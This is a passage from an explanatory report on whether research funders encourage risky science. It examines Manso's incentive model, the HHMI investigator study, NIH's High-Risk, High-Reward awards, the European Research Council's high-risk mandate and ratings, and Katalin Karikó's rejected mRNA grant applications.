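The economist Gustavo Manso had given a theoretical reason why such terms might lead to more adventurous research. In his model, from *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011), a person works for two periods. In each, they can use a familiar method with a known chance of success, try a new method with an unknown chance, or avoid working. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but if it does, it becomes more likely than the familiar one to succeed the next time.

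Suppose a scientist's familiar method succeeds half the time. The new method has a 40% chance of being one that always works, and otherwise it never works. Two periods with the familiar method produce one success on average. A scientist who tries the new method, and returns to the familiar one if it fails, can expect more:

0.4 + (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 1.1 successes

A funder should therefore want the scientist to explore. But if the funder renews the grant only after a success in the first period, the familiar method gives a 50% chance of renewal and the new one only 40%, so a scientist who wants to keep the laboratory open will choose the familiar method. If the funder instead pays for both periods and bases renewal on the result of the second, the familiar method still gives a 50% chance, but exploring gives 70%. An early failure no longer ends the funding, and what the scientist learns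 from it improves the later result. The funder still needs the later test, because a scientist with guaranteed funding would have no financial reason to work hard.

In Manso's model, the best contract for encouraging exploration can pay more for a failure followed by a success than for a success followed by a failure. An early success suggests that the scientist used the familiar method. If the new method is very likely to fail at first, the contract may even reward early failure. The funder has to commit to these terms in advance, because cutting off funding after a failure may look sensible at the time. The scientist also needs prompt feedback to know when to switch methods.

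In the model, the threat of losing funding after a failure discourages people from exploring, but it also discourages them from shirking. Whether it helps or hurts depends on which effect is stronger.

Azoulay and colleagues extended the model to cover the freedom to change projects. If the scientist in the example had to keep the same project for both periods, the new method would produce 0.8 successes on average and the familiar one 1, so the new method is worth trying only if the scientist can abandon it.

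The model explains how a funder can encourage exploration, but not whether it should. In Manso's example, the familiar method succeeds half the time, while the new one has a 30% chance of success at first and a 70% chance after a success. Over two periods, exploring produces 0.86 successes on average, compared with 1 for the familiar method. Over five periods, it produces at least 2.54, compared with 2.5, because the scientist can use a successful new method for longer. A long term can therefore make exploration more valuable to the funder as well as less risky for the scientist.

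### The investigators and their controls

Azoulay and colleagues studied 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. HHMI did not provide information on the runners-up, so the researchers compared the appointees with 393 winners of early-career prizes from the Pew, Searle, Beckman, Packard and Rita Allen programmes. Like HHMI, these programmes choose promising people rather than projects. But their awards lasted only a few years and paid about 35% as much as a typical R01, so the winners still needed NIH grants.

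The HHMI investigators already had better records when HHMI appointed them. They had published an average of 8.5 papers in the top 1% by citations, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. To make the groups more alike, the researchers estimated each scientist's probability *p* of an HHMI appointment. They based it on the highly cited papers the scientist had published as head of a laboratory, NIH funding, career age, gender, degree, type of laboratory and the number of nominations HHMI allowed the scientist's university. They then weighted each prize winner in proportion to:

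*p* / (1 − *p*)

A prize winner with a 50% chance of appointment gets a weight of 1, and one with a 10% chance gets 0.11. The comparison thus depends mostly on prize winners who resembled HHMI investigators. The researchers dropped four HHMI investigators whose records no prize winner could match and 45 prize winners who had very little chance of appointment. This left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners.

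In their preferred analysis, they also compared each scientist's output in 1986–1994 with that in 1998–2006, then subtracted the change among the weighted prize winners from the change among the HHMI investigators. This removes the effect of any constant difference between the groups, such as a lasting difference in ability.

### More successes and somewhat more failures

The estimated effect of an HHMI appointment was largest for the most highly cited papers.

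| Papers | Increase |
|---|---|
| All | 39% |
| Top 25% by citations | 31% |
| Top 5% | 55% |
| Top 1% | 97% |

The estimate for the top 1% is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 23% to 215%, and a simpler before-and-after comparison without the weights gives an increase of 44%. The investigators did no better than the controls for the first three years after appointment, so an assessment at that point would have found no benefit. A clear difference appeared only after four or five years.

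Azoulay and colleagues also looked for failures, since exploration should produce more of them. They counted a paper as a flop if its citation percentile was lower than that of the scientist's least cited paper before appointment. HHMI investigators had about a third more flops than the weighted controls. The researchers call this suggestive evidence that HHMI was not simply picking rising stars, since doing only that should not lead to more flops.

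But with the same kind of weighting, HHMI investigators also published about 25% more papers, so most of the additional flops may reflect greater output. A flop was also defined relative to the investigator's own least cited early paper. For one investigator, that paper was at the 52nd percentile, so a later paper at the 50th counted as a flop. When the researchers instead counted papers in the bottom quarter of the whole field, the estimate was too imprecise to show whether HHMI investigators had more of them.

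The keywords on the investigators' papers give more direct evidence of exploration. About 8.5% of the keywords that HHMI investigators used after appointment had appeared in their earlier papers, compared with 10.4% for the prize winners, and a difference remained after weighting. The investigators' keywords were also newer to science, but only by roughly eight months, or about 3% of the average keyword age of 23 years, so the change of direction was clearer than the increase in novelty. A wider range of journals also cited their work.

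The 73 investigators trained 83 future winners of the early-career prizes, or 1.1 each, while the 393 controls trained 90, or 0.2 each. About a third of the investigators became members of the National Academy of Sciences, compared with 4% of the controls. The researchers put little weight on these figures, which they did not adjust for earlier differences. Strong students may seek out HHMI laboratories, and HHMI investigators already in the Academy can vote for new members.

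### Whether the terms caused the difference

HHMI tries to choose scientists who will excel, so some of them would have outperformed NIH grantees without its support. With adjustments only for basic characteristics such as age and degree, HHMI investigators had 162% more papers in the top 1%. The preferred estimate is 97%, which suggests that differences between the groups before appointment account for much of the larger gap. The method adjusts for measured differences in past performance and for constant personal differences.

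Azoulay and colleagues concede that their comparison cannot rule out the possibility that HHMI's judges spotted scientists who were about to do great work. HHMI gave nominees letter grades rather than precise scores, so the researchers could not compare scientists who narrowly won an appointment with those who narrowly missed one.

Bold scientists might also seek out HHMI. The researchers reply that candidates did not apply but were nominated by universities, which had only a few places to fill. That makes self-selection less likely, though universities may have nominated their boldest people. The reply does not hold for newer investigators, because scientists applied directly by 2019, according to eCALS's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute Investigator Program competition now open* (2019).

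The design does not remove the effect of money. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that HHMI investigators published no more papers per dollar than NIH grantees. They argue that this may be the wrong test, because if good ideas are scarce, extra money cannot increase output in proportion. They also think the evidence on changes of research direction is less open to the objection about money. But money makes it easier to change direction, since a laboratory with a large budget can buy new equipment and hire people with different skills while continuing its old work.

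Prestige is less of a problem. If HHMI's name alone attracted citations, papers that investigators had published before their appointment should have gained citations afterwards. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang tested this in a separate study and found only a modest effect. Prestige could still help in other ways, such as by attracting better students, and Azoulay and colleagues think adventurous students and postdocs probably chose HHMI laboratories. In *Howard Hughes Medical Institute to limit eligible universities for Investigator Program* (Montanari, 2024), the neuroscientist Cory Miller complained that the "vast majority" of HHMI investigators had trained with an earlier investigator, but gave no figures.

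Even if the funding terms caused part of the improvement, the study cannot show which of them mattered, because every investigator received the longer funding period, the lenient first review, the detailed feedback and the freedom to change projects.

### Experiments and evidence from companies

A laboratory experiment can test incentives without adjusting for a funder's choice of people. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso asked participants to run a simulated lemonade stand and decide where to put it. One group received a fixed wage, another a share of the profits throughout, and a third a share of the profits only in the second half.

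According to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*, 80% of participants paid for later profits ended the game at the best location, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those paid a share of profits throughout. Removing the penalty for early failure seems to have helped, and rewarding later success helped further, as Manso's model predicts. But the participants were not choosing research projects, and the game always had a best location to find, whereas a scientist with a new idea can't be sure there is anything to find.

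In a different paper also called *Motivating Innovation*, Rosokha and Younge found that conditions that triggered loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, led participants to explore more. Protecting people from losses may therefore not be the only way to encourage exploration.

Some evidence from companies supports Manso's model. Manso cites a study by Tian and Wang in which start-ups were more innovative if their investors tolerated failure. In another, by Lerner and Wulf, companies that gave their heads of research more long-term rewards had more heavily cited patents, while short-term rewards made no difference. But companies choose their own pay schemes, and investors choose their companies, so these studies have the same selection problem as the HHMI comparison.

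### What the comparison implies for NIH

The HHMI study compares two packages of funding, so it does not show that NIH panels punish risk. A scientist could do better under HHMI's package even if NIH panels were neutral about risk. The study's only evidence on panels' judgements is that HHMI investigators' R01 applications between 2003 and 2008 scored worse than the controls', averaging 178 against 162 on a scale from 100 (best) to 500. Azoulay and colleagues think this fits the view that NIH review discourages exploration, but they also note that scientists with secure HHMI money may put less effort into their NIH applications. Azoulay and Greenblatt's study of grant renewals is better evidence on how panels treat risk.

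The result also does not show that HHMI's terms would work for average applicants. The study covers elite scientists whom universities had nominated and HHMI had then screened. Tolerating early failure is less risky when nearly everyone in a programme is able and motivated, and a wider programme would include more people whose failures came from poor ideas or lack of effort. Azoulay and colleagues concede a similar point about talent and add that detailed feedback takes up leading scientists' time, so its quality might fall if the programme grew. NIH also has to spread its money across many universities and defend its choices to Congress, and those choices are easier to defend when it can point to the merits of a project rather than a person.

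In their 2012 review of NIH, Azoulay and colleagues proposed renewable ten-year grants with a review after five years. They argued that NIH's existing alternatives lacked some of the necessary features. The Pioneer Award, for example, selects people but cannot be renewed. They also urged NIH to test reforms by random assignment. If NIH randomly assigned qualified applicants to either long grants or R01s with the same annual budget, it could separate the effect of the grant terms from the effects of selection and money. The trial would have to run for well over five years, given how long HHMI investigators took to outperform NIH grantees.

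## The NIH High-Risk, High-Reward Research program

NIH has run a separate competition for risky research since 2004, when it created the Pioneer Award. According to NIH's account, biomedical researchers had complained that R01 review limited risk-taking by requiring detailed experimental plans and preliminary data. Many also argued that an applicant's past innovations predict future ones and should count heavily in selection. In response, NIH dropped the requirement for preliminary data, which helps people with untried ideas, but it also favored people who have already succeeded by giving weight to past achievements.

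### The four awards

The Pioneer Award is now one of four five-year awards in the High-Risk, High-Reward Research program. The table combines NIH's description of the awards with the budgets and selection criteria in its *Concept Clearance of Common Fund High-Risk, High-Reward Research Program NOFOs* (2025).

| Award | Created | Open to | Selection based on | Direct costs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
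| Pioneer | 2004 | Any career stage | Person | $700,000 |
| New Innovator | 2007 | Early-stage investigators | Person and project | $300,000 |
| Transformative Research | 2009 | Individuals or teams at any career stage | Project | Flexible |
| Early Independence | 2011 | People who have just finished a doctorate or clinical training | Person and project | $250,000 |

Pioneer applicants must propose a new research direction and spend at least 51% of their research effort on it. Azoulay and Greenblatt found that NIH was less likely to renew the grants of investigators who had changed direction, so the Pioneer Award requires a kind of risk that ordinary panels seem to penalise. Winners can spend up to 49% of their research effort on safer work in case the new direction fails.

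The Early Independence Award lets junior scientists skip the postdoc and start their own research immediately. Applicants must have finished their training within the previous 16 months or expect to finish within the next 12, and each institution can submit only two applications. The award spares winners several years of waiting, but NIH gives only about a dozen a year, too few to have much effect on the average age at first grant.

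### How review differs from an R01

Applicants don't need preliminary data or a detailed experimental plan, and reviewers assess applications in several phases, according to NIH's *Concept Clearance for the Common Fund High-Risk, High-Reward Research Program* (2020). NIH expects applicants to have a vision of what they want to achieve, but the goal is often more distant than in an ordinary grant. Reviewers emphasise a project's riskiness and its potential to drive innovative research in related areas, according to NIH's *ACD Working Group on High-Risk, High-Reward Programs*. In an R01 review, by contrast, rigor and feasibility make up one of the two scored factors.

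NIH has to manage the risk in some other way. According to its meeting slides, *ACD High-Risk, High-Reward Working Group Update* (2019), it does so by "emphasizing past accomplishments during review" and by letting investigators change course during the award. The freedom to change course resembles HHMI's terms. The emphasis on past accomplishments reduces the chance of funding someone who cannot do the work, but it also favours people who already have a strong record.

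The Transformative Research Award is the only one of the four that NIH describes as purely project-based, and its reviewers used to read anonymised applications. NIH announced in 2025 that it would end this practice because its simplified review framework already places less emphasis on the investigator and institution. But reviewers who don't score an applicant's reputation may still be influenced by it. Under the framework, reviewers also now score feasibility in a competition meant for ideas whose feasibility is in doubt.

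### Size of the programme

Most of the money comes from the Common Fund, which pays for programmes that span NIH's institutes. The table shows how many awards NIH planned to make with Common Fund money in 2020 and 2026, and how many it made from all sources in 2023 and 2024.

| Fiscal year | Pioneer | New Innovator | Transformative | Early Independence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 (planned) | 7 | 33 | 7 | 10 | 57 |
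| 2023 | 8 | 58 | 6 | 13 | 85 |
| 2024 | 8 | 40 | 7 | 12 | 67 |
| 2026 (planned) | 8 | 26 | 7 | 13 | 54 |

The number of New Innovator Awards varies most, partly because it depends on contributions from other parts of NIH. Six of these parts helped pay for the 2023 round and three for the 2024 round. The planned figures exclude any awards that such contributions would add, so the table overstates the fall between 2024 and 2026.

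The 2024 round was worth about $207 million over five years. If NIH funded a round of that size every year, the programme would cost about $207 million a year, since five rounds would overlap and each would spend a fifth of its total. That is roughly 0.4% of NIH's annual budget of about $47 billion. The programme also makes few awards compared with the thousands of research project grants that NIH makes each year. Even if it chose risky projects perfectly, it would be too small to offset a general tendency toward caution in R01 review.

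The Common Fund's planned budget for new awards fell from $97.4 million in NIH (2020) to about $60 million in the plan for 2026, while the planned number of awards fell only from 57 to 54. Part of the budget drop may come from payment timing, since NIH now pays for New Innovator Awards in instalments that each cover several years.

### Who applies and who wins

In 2019 a working group of the Advisory Committee to the NIH Director reviewed the programme. Its co-chairs were Lawrence Tabak, a senior NIH official, and Brendan Lee of Baylor College of Medicine. NIH asked the group to examine how well the awards worked and why women, underrepresented groups and many types of institution were scarce among applicants and winners. An analysis of past winners had found that most were white men and came from well-resourced, research-intensive institutions.

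The make-up of the winners alone cannot show whether reviewers favoured these scientists. If 70% of applicants came from wealthy institutions and so did 70% of winners, the imbalance would have arisen before review. A post from the blog Datahound, republished by Hippo Reads, gives some evidence on both application and review. Its author had tried to persuade scientists to apply for the Pioneer Award and found that some did not know about it, while others thought their chances too poor to apply, even when encouraged. For the New Innovator Award, African American applicants had the lowest success rate and Asian applicants a slightly higher one, but the differences were not statistically significant. The Early Independence Award seemed to have had no African American winners when the post was written, though NIH had made few of these awards.

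Selection on past accomplishments could produce an imbalance even if reviewers treated everyone's record the same way. Scientists at wealthy institutions have better equipment and more students, which makes it easier to build the record that reviewers look for. This matters for risk as well as fairness, because researchers at less prominent universities who have unorthodox ideas and ordinary records are among the most likely to be turned down by R01 panels, and a competition that weighs records heavily may turn them down again.

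### The outcome evaluations

NIH commissioned the Science and Technology Policy Institute (STPI), a research centre run by the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses, to evaluate the Pioneer and New Innovator awards. In its 2019 summary of the evidence, NIH wrote that both awards "show enhanced productivity over traditional R01 grants".

As with the HHMI comparison, the winners may have been better scientists to begin with and may have had more money. A Pioneer Award now pays about three times the annual direct costs of the average R01 in 2007. Even allowing for inflation, a Pioneer winner would need to produce far more than an R01 holder to match the R01's output per dollar. Comparing Pioneer winners with HHMI investigators reduces the differences in talent and freedom, but it cannot show what the same people would have done with an R01.

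Applicants who narrowly missed an award make a better comparison group. From 2007 to 2009, NIH made 115 New Innovator Awards, and another 120 early-career applicants scored well in review but received no award. IDA describes a separate report for NIH in which STPI compared the two groups. Both groups had chosen to compete for high-risk research funding and had impressed the reviewers, which removes much of the difference in ambition and ability. The winners may still have been somewhat stronger. The finalists could also seek other grants, so the comparison shows the effect of the award relative to whatever funding they found instead.

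Groups of this size are also too small to reveal much about breakthroughs. If 10% of finalists made a major discovery, the rate among winners would have to be about 19% for the difference to be statistically significant. A smaller but still valuable improvement would probably go undetected. The Pioneer Award is even harder to assess this way because a typical recent round has had only seven or eight winners.

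### Whether the programme funds risk

High average impact does not show that a funder takes risks. For example, a funder that supports accomplished scientists whose projects each have a 90% chance of a result worth 10 would average 9 per project. One that supports projects with a 20% chance of a result worth 40 would average 8. An evaluation that compared only average citations would favour the first funder, though it takes much less risk, and programme managers who wanted good evaluations would learn to choose the same kind of project.

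The number of failures would be more informative than the productivity figures in NIH's summary, but the summary does not give it. Any count would depend heavily on the definition of failure. Suppose eight Pioneer winners each pursue an idea with a 30% chance of working, and those whose ideas fail switch to something more promising. On average, between five and six of the original ideas will fail. Evaluators may find no failures if they count only awards that produced no papers, but they will find most of them if they count original ideas that did not work. Because NIH encourages winners to change course, only the second definition tests whether the programme backs risky ideas.

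On that definition, the results of even one round can suggest whether the funded projects were risky. If each of eight projects had a 30% chance of success, the chance that all eight would succeed is less than one in 10,000, compared with about 43% if each had a 90% chance. A round in which every original idea worked would therefore suggest that the reviewers had chosen safe projects, or that the applicants had already done the risky part. Judging whether the program produces breakthroughs takes longer, because if each of seven Transformative Research projects had a 10% chance of one, there would be a 48% chance that the round produced none.

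Expert ratings of risk avoid the long wait for results, but they depend on what the experts know. A project that succeeded looks less risky in hindsight, so raters should see the original proposal without the results. Another approach is to count the winners' hits and flops, as Azoulay and colleagues did for HHMI investigators.

The programme's design suggests that it mainly funds outstanding or promising people and gives them room to take risks. Of the 54 awards planned for 2026, 47 depend at least partly on the person. Their projects can still be risky, because an excellent record shows that a scientist can run a difficult experiment but not that the hypothesis is true. Pioneer winners must also start in a new direction, which makes it harder for them to use the award to continue their existing work. But a panel that can fund only eight people does not have to choose those with the most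 uncertain ideas, and the emphasis on past accomplishments gives it a reason to prefer those most likely to produce something good.

Winners also have reason to be careful because the Pioneer Award cannot be renewed. If an idea fails in the fourth year, the winner has little time to collect the preliminary data that a study section will look for in the next R01 application. The five-year term may encourage projects that could fail early, such as a decisive test of a new method, more than projects that need a decade to show results.

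### The awards in 2025 and 2026

The programme has continued through the recent changes at NIH. It is the only Common Fund programme exempt from a ten-year limit, so it does not have to leave the Fund when that time is up. In June 2025 NIH invited applications for the Pioneer and New Innovator awards, with deadlines in September and August respectively, according to NIH's *Common Fund Programs with Open Funding Opportunities*. As of November 20, 2025, none of the four awards had an open call.

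Research institutions announced new winners in October 2026. Caltech (2026) reported grants to Mitchell Guttman, who is building a platform for developing antibodies, and Markus Meister, who studies how the brain organises behaviour. Xin Gu and Nicholas Polizzi of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute won New Innovator Awards, according to OncLive's *Two Dana-Farber Researchers Receive Prestigious New Innovator Award* (2026). All four competitions for the next round, fiscal year 2027, had opened in late June and closed between August 17 and September 10, according to *NIH's Entire High-Risk Portfolio Comes Due in Eight Days* (2026), a blog post by the grant-services company Granted.

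The National Cancer Institute has introduced a "2+3" award for innovative, high-risk projects that might otherwise fail in traditional peer review, and it will choose them from R01 applications, according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI’s new “2+3” grants aim to reward high-risk research* (2026). Scientists would not have to know about a special programme or believe that they could win it, which were the obstacles that the Datahound author faced. The institute could also compare the chosen projects with similar R01 applications that it passed over. But it cannot choose risky ideas that applicants leave out of their R01 proposals.

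## The European Research Council's mandate for high-risk, high-gain research

The European Union founded a whole agency, the European Research Council (ERC), on the idea of funding risky research, whereas NIH confines its competition for such research to a small programme. The ERC opened in 2007 and funds researchers in every field of science and the humanities. Its founding mission statement made scientific excellence the only selection criterion but particularly encouraged "high risk/high gain pioneering proposals". *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022) reports that the ERC had about €7.7 billion in its first seven years and funded roughly 4,400 of 43,000 applications. The ERC's history is a test of whether a funder can make panels bolder by telling them to take risks.

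### Grants and panels

A Scientific Council of eminent researchers designs the ERC's schemes and appoints its panels. Applicants choose their own topics and teams, and most grants last up to five years. The table shows the three main types in 2013. Before then, Starting Grants covered researchers from 2 to 12 years after the PhD.

| Grant | Open to | Normal maximum | Average age of winners |
|---|---|---|---|
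| Starting | 2–7 years after the PhD | €1.5 million | 35 |
| Consolidator | 7–12 years after the PhD | €2 million | 40 |
| Advanced | Established researchers with a strong record of at least 10 years | €2.5 million | 52 |

A fourth type, the Synergy Grant, gives two to four lead investigators up to €14 million over six years to work on a problem together.

Panels choose the winners in two steps. In the period that Veugelers and colleagues studied, there were 25 panels, each with a chair and 12 to 16 members. In the first step, panel members read a short proposal and a CV from each of 100 to 200 applicants, and let slightly more than a fifth through. In the second, they read each full proposal along with reports from outside specialists, usually five to eight. They also interviewed early-career applicants, but not applicants for Advanced Grants. About half of the proposals in this step won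 funding.

### How panels handled risk

The Scientific Council reminded panels of the high-risk, high-gain mission at an introductory meeting, then left the decisions to them. One panel member later warned applicants not to be fooled by the slogan and added, "do not forget the feasibility aspects".

*Conservatism and risk-taking in peer review* (Luukkonen, 2012) draws on interviews with panel members and chairs from the ERC's early years. Luukkonen argues that potentially groundbreaking proposals tend to be controversial and uncertain, and that panels can judge them only against current knowledge, which limits their ability to recognise truly innovative work. Panels also usually tried to reach a consensus. Luukkonen concluded that peer review "in some ways constrains the promotion of truly innovative research", despite the ERC's aims. Interviews can show how panellists thought about risk,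 but not how many good proposals they rejected as too risky.

More direct evidence about consensus comes from another funder, the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Franzoni and Veugelers describe a study by Feliciani and colleagues in which individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. After the panels met, however, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to win funding than conventional ones with the same average score. The average success rate was 21.4%. The penalty seems to have arisen when panels decided jointly, as Luukkonen's account would predict.

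### Whether novel researchers were less likely to win

Veugelers and colleagues examined 10,036 ERC applications from 2007 to 2013. Their data covered every winner and samples of rejected applicants, which they weighted to represent the whole pool. They could not see the proposals or the panels' scores, so they measured the novelty of the papers each applicant had published in the previous five years. As in the Swiss study of Sinergia applicants, they looked for new pairs of journals in each paper's references. About 14% of applicants had at least one paper in the most novel 1% of its field and year, and 27% had one in the top 1% by citations.

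Overall, applicants with a highly novel paper won grants about as often as other applicants. They should have done better than average, because they were also more likely to have a highly cited paper, and applicants with highly cited papers succeeded at about twice the average rate. After adjustment for citations, number of papers, gender, career stage, country, field and year, they were less likely to be funded than other applicants. In Boudreau and colleagues' medical grant experiment, the penalty for novelty also appeared clearly only after adjustment.

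The penalty is a coefficient of −0.19 in a probit model, which uses the normal distribution to turn an applicant's characteristics into a probability. Let Φ(*z*) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. For an applicant who would otherwise have a 10% chance, *z* is −1.28, and the chance becomes:

Φ(−1.28 − 0.19) ≈ 0.07

A highly novel paper therefore lowers a 10% chance to about 7%. The next table applies the model's estimates to otherwise similar applicants with different records, assuming a 10% chance for an applicant with neither kind of paper.

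| Papers in the past five years | Chance of a grant |
|---|---|
| Neither highly novel nor highly cited | 10% |
| Highly novel only | 7% |
| Both | 15% |
| Highly cited only | 20% |

Novelty thus carried a penalty even for applicants with highly cited work, whom a high-risk, high-gain funder might be expected to want most.

Veugelers and colleagues emphasise that the novelty penalty was larger for early-career applicants, but the difference is small. The coefficients are −0.21 for them and −0.17 for Advanced applicants, and the standard errors are large enough that chance could easily explain the gap. In the published version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025), the penalty also depends on where applicants work. Franzoni and Veugelers report that early-career applicants at top institutions escaped it, and think panels tolerate novelty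 from people they already trust.

The novelty penalty was about the same in both steps of the evaluation, even though panels rely most on CVs in the first. This suggests that quick CV screening is not the main cause, although it might lead panels to undervalue novel papers, which tend to appear in less prestigious journals and take longer to attract citations. The penalty was smaller under a looser definition of novelty, the top 5% of papers rather than the top 1%.

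The study's main weakness is that the novelty of a researcher's papers may not match the novelty of the proposal they submit. It also cannot separate a penalty for risk from a penalty for novelty. The 2022 version treated novelty as a proxy for risk, while the title of the 2025 version replaced "risky research" with "novel research". Veugelers served on the ERC's Scientific Council from 2013 to 2018.

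### Whether winners did more novel work

Even if panels favour conventional researchers, a long and generous grant could encourage the winners to try something new. To test this, Veugelers and colleagues compared applicants' papers from the five years before the call with those from the five years after it:

effect of the grant = change among winners − change among rejected applicants

Veugelers and colleagues found no effect on novelty for Advanced Grant winners. Early-career winners became more likely to publish a highly novel paper, relative to rejected applicants, but this effect disappeared with the looser definition of novelty. The effect was largest in comparison with applicants rejected at the second step, where about 60% of it came from a decline among the rejected applicants rather than a rise among the winners. They cautiously suggest that rejected applicants had learned that novelty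 is not rewarded and were preparing safer applications. A simpler explanation is that rejected applicants had less money to try new things.

In *How Groundbreaking is ERC-Funded Science?*, Ciarli, Visentin and Yildiz (2025) studied applicants from 2014 to 2020 and found that grants did not significantly increase the novelty of winners' work compared with that of similarly excellent applicants who missed out. They suggest that selection may favour safer research, but comparing changes after the award provides little evidence of how panels chose the winners.

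Veugelers and colleagues also did not find that ERC grants made winners more likely to publish a paper in the top 1% by citations. By contrast, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that HHMI's long-term support roughly doubled the number of such papers. The two results are hard to compare because the ERC study recorded only whether a researcher had at least one such paper, not how many. The HHMI effect also took four or five years to appear, and the ERC study stopped five years after the call.

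### The ERC's ratings of completed projects

The ERC has also asked scientists to judge what its grants achieved. Between 2015 and 2022, they graded a random sample of about 40% of the projects from its first seven years, normally two years after each project ended. The European Research Council's *The ERC pioneering years* (2024) reports that they rated 20% of the projects as scientific breakthroughs, 58% as major advances and 20% as incremental, and found no appreciable contribution in the other 2%.

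The Scientific Council chose the raters, who worked in 25 panels of three or four, with help from outside specialists. At least one member of each panel had never served on an ERC panel or held an ERC grant, and had not applied for one in the past five years. The others had ERC panel experience, but nobody could rate a project they had helped select. Raters read the original project description, the investigator's final report and the publications, and used citation statistics only as supporting evidence.

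These safeguards reduce conflicts of interest but don't ensure that the raters applied a strict standard. The ERC defined a breakthrough as revolutionary work, such as a new paradigm or a tool that had "swept through a field". If a fifth of its 4,400 early grants met that definition, the ERC would have funded about 880 revolutionary projects in seven years, so the raters were probably generous. They also didn't grade rejected proposals or projects from other funders for comparison. The sample left out a small number of projects with unusual histories, such as those that ended unexpectedly early, and some of these may have been failures.

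### Whether so few failures fit the mandate

A funder of high-risk research should expect many projects to fail, yet almost four-fifths of the ERC's projects produced at least a major advance. The ERC replies that its panels did take risks, because a considerable number of the incremental or unsuccessful projects were high-risk. The European Research Council (2021) argued that an absence of such projects could have suggested that panels were unwilling to take enough risk. But even a cautious funder has some risky projects that disappoint, so this test is easy to pass. The ERC concludes only that its panels accepted a "moderate" amount of risk.

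A better defence of the low failure rate is that a project can produce something valuable even if its original idea fails, as with NIH's Pioneer Award, and a five-year grant can support several ideas. If each project pursued two independent ideas, each with a 50% chance of producing a major advance, half of the ideas would fail. But both would fail in only 25% of projects, close to the 22% that the raters judged incremental or worse.

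The raters also classed about 65% of the projects as having been high-risk, high-gain when the ERC funded them. These projects accounted for 83% of the breakthroughs, and their breakthrough rate was about 26%, compared with 10% for the rest. However, the raters already knew the results, which may have made successful projects look more ambitious, and they judged risk and gain in a single question. In the 2020 round, 88% of the high-risk, high-gain projects produced a major advance or a breakthrough, compared with 81% of all projects. The ERC took this as evidence that funding risky research does not lower performance. But if the projects rated as risky failed less often than the others, the raters were probably measuring promise more than risk.

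The raters' explanations for weak results show how hard it is to accept failure, even at a funder with a mandate to support high-risk research. Apart from general underperformance, the most common reason was that a project had been too ambitious. Other projects had been too timid, met technical problems or relied on a hypothesis that turned out to be wrong. Some raters thought the selection panels should have spotted the weak hypotheses. They also recommended that applicants test critical ideas early, where feasible, and include contingency plans. Contingency plans can make a risky project more productive, but requiring early tests could bring back the demand for preliminary data that keeps untried ideas out of NIH competitions.

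### How the ERC dropped "high-risk, high-gain"

By 2021 the mission statement on the ERC's website no longer mentioned high-risk research, though panels still used the phrase as a criterion. The ERC removed the phrase from its 2024 calls. Leptin (2024), the ERC's president, explained the decision in *Evaluation of research proposals*. Leptin acknowledged that funders often use the phrase to discourage conservatism, but called it potentially confusing, because researchers can do groundbreaking work with little risk of failure if their preliminary data show that an exciting approach is likely to work. The ERC now prefers to call the proposals it wants ambitious, creative and original. Panels primarily judge a project's "ground-breaking nature, ambition and feasibility".

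Leptin is right that a project can be novel without being risky. But the example describes someone who has already taken the risk, so it does not help an applicant whose idea is still untested. Panels still judge feasibility, but the phrase that encouraged them to accept a chance of failure is gone. Research Professional News' *ERC's changed motto may be a canny pitch to cautious politicians* offers a political explanation for the change.

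The ERC changed other rules at the same time, some of which could help researchers who do novel work. Applicants now list up to ten research achievements of any kind and can explain why each mattered. The ERC also dropped its reference to publications in leading journals, where novel papers are less likely to appear. Veugelers and colleagues' data end in 2013, so they cannot show whether these changes reduced the penalty.

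The ERC has used its ratings to argue for more money in the EU's next research programme, which begins in 2028. The number of grants rose from nearly 300 in 2007 to 900 in 2013, while the share of breakthroughs stayed roughly stable. In a foreword to the 2024 review, Leptin wrote that the ERC could fund twice as much excellent research without lowering its standards. The ratings support this only weakly, because demand for grants also grew, so panels may not have had to accept lower-ranked proposals as the budget rose. The legislation for each EU research programme requires the ERC to judge proposals on excellence alone, so whether that rule continues after 2027 depends on the next programme's legislation.

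## Rejected proposals that later proved important

The ERC's raters graded only projects that the ERC had funded. A rejected proposal usually produces no results to grade, but sometimes the scientist finds another way to do the work and it proves important. Critics of peer review often cite such cases, though many of the accounts rest on the scientist's own memory and some popular versions are wrong.

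### Katalin Karikó and messenger RNA

Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries a gene's instructions to the part of the cell that makes proteins. Karikó, a biochemist at the University of Pennsylvania, wanted to treat disease by giving patients mRNA for a protein they needed, for instance to repair the brain after a stroke. According to the Academy of Achievement, she submitted her first grant application, for gene therapy with mRNA, in 1990. By her account in Medical Xpress (2023), she spent much of that decade writing more applications, and the university demoted her as the rejections accumulated.

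According to Salon (2021), potential backers found Katalin Karikó's ideas too novel or believed that the human body would not allow mRNA vaccines to work. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that mRNA degrades easily and that most interest at the time was in gene therapy with DNA, which is more stable. Elliot Barnathan, the cardiologist who hired Karikó, told the paper that her idea was "completely heretical at the time". These accounts are recollections from decades later, not the reviewers' written critiques.

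Karikó was able to continue her mRNA research because other scientists gave her a place in their laboratories. She never ran her own laboratory and won only one grant, according to Science Friday. In 1997 she met the immunologist Drew Weissman while waiting for a photocopier, according to Nordic Life Science's *Katalin Karikó*. In 2005 they published a way to alter mRNA chemically so that it no longer provoked a strong immune reaction. The finding helped make the Covid-19 vaccines possible and won them a Nobel Prize in 2023.

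Karikó wrote her early applications years before anyone had solved the problem of the immune reaction, and they concerned treatments, not the Covid vaccines that funders are popularly said to have turned down. A reviewer in 1990 could reasonably have doubted that the treatments would work. The later rejections are harder to defend. Times Higher Education's *Vaccine pioneers overcame rejection and demotion to win Nobel* (2023) reports that funders and journals kept rejecting the pair's research until it won public acclaim, so some rejections came after the 2005 paper had removed a major obstacle.

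### Mario Capecchi and gene targeting

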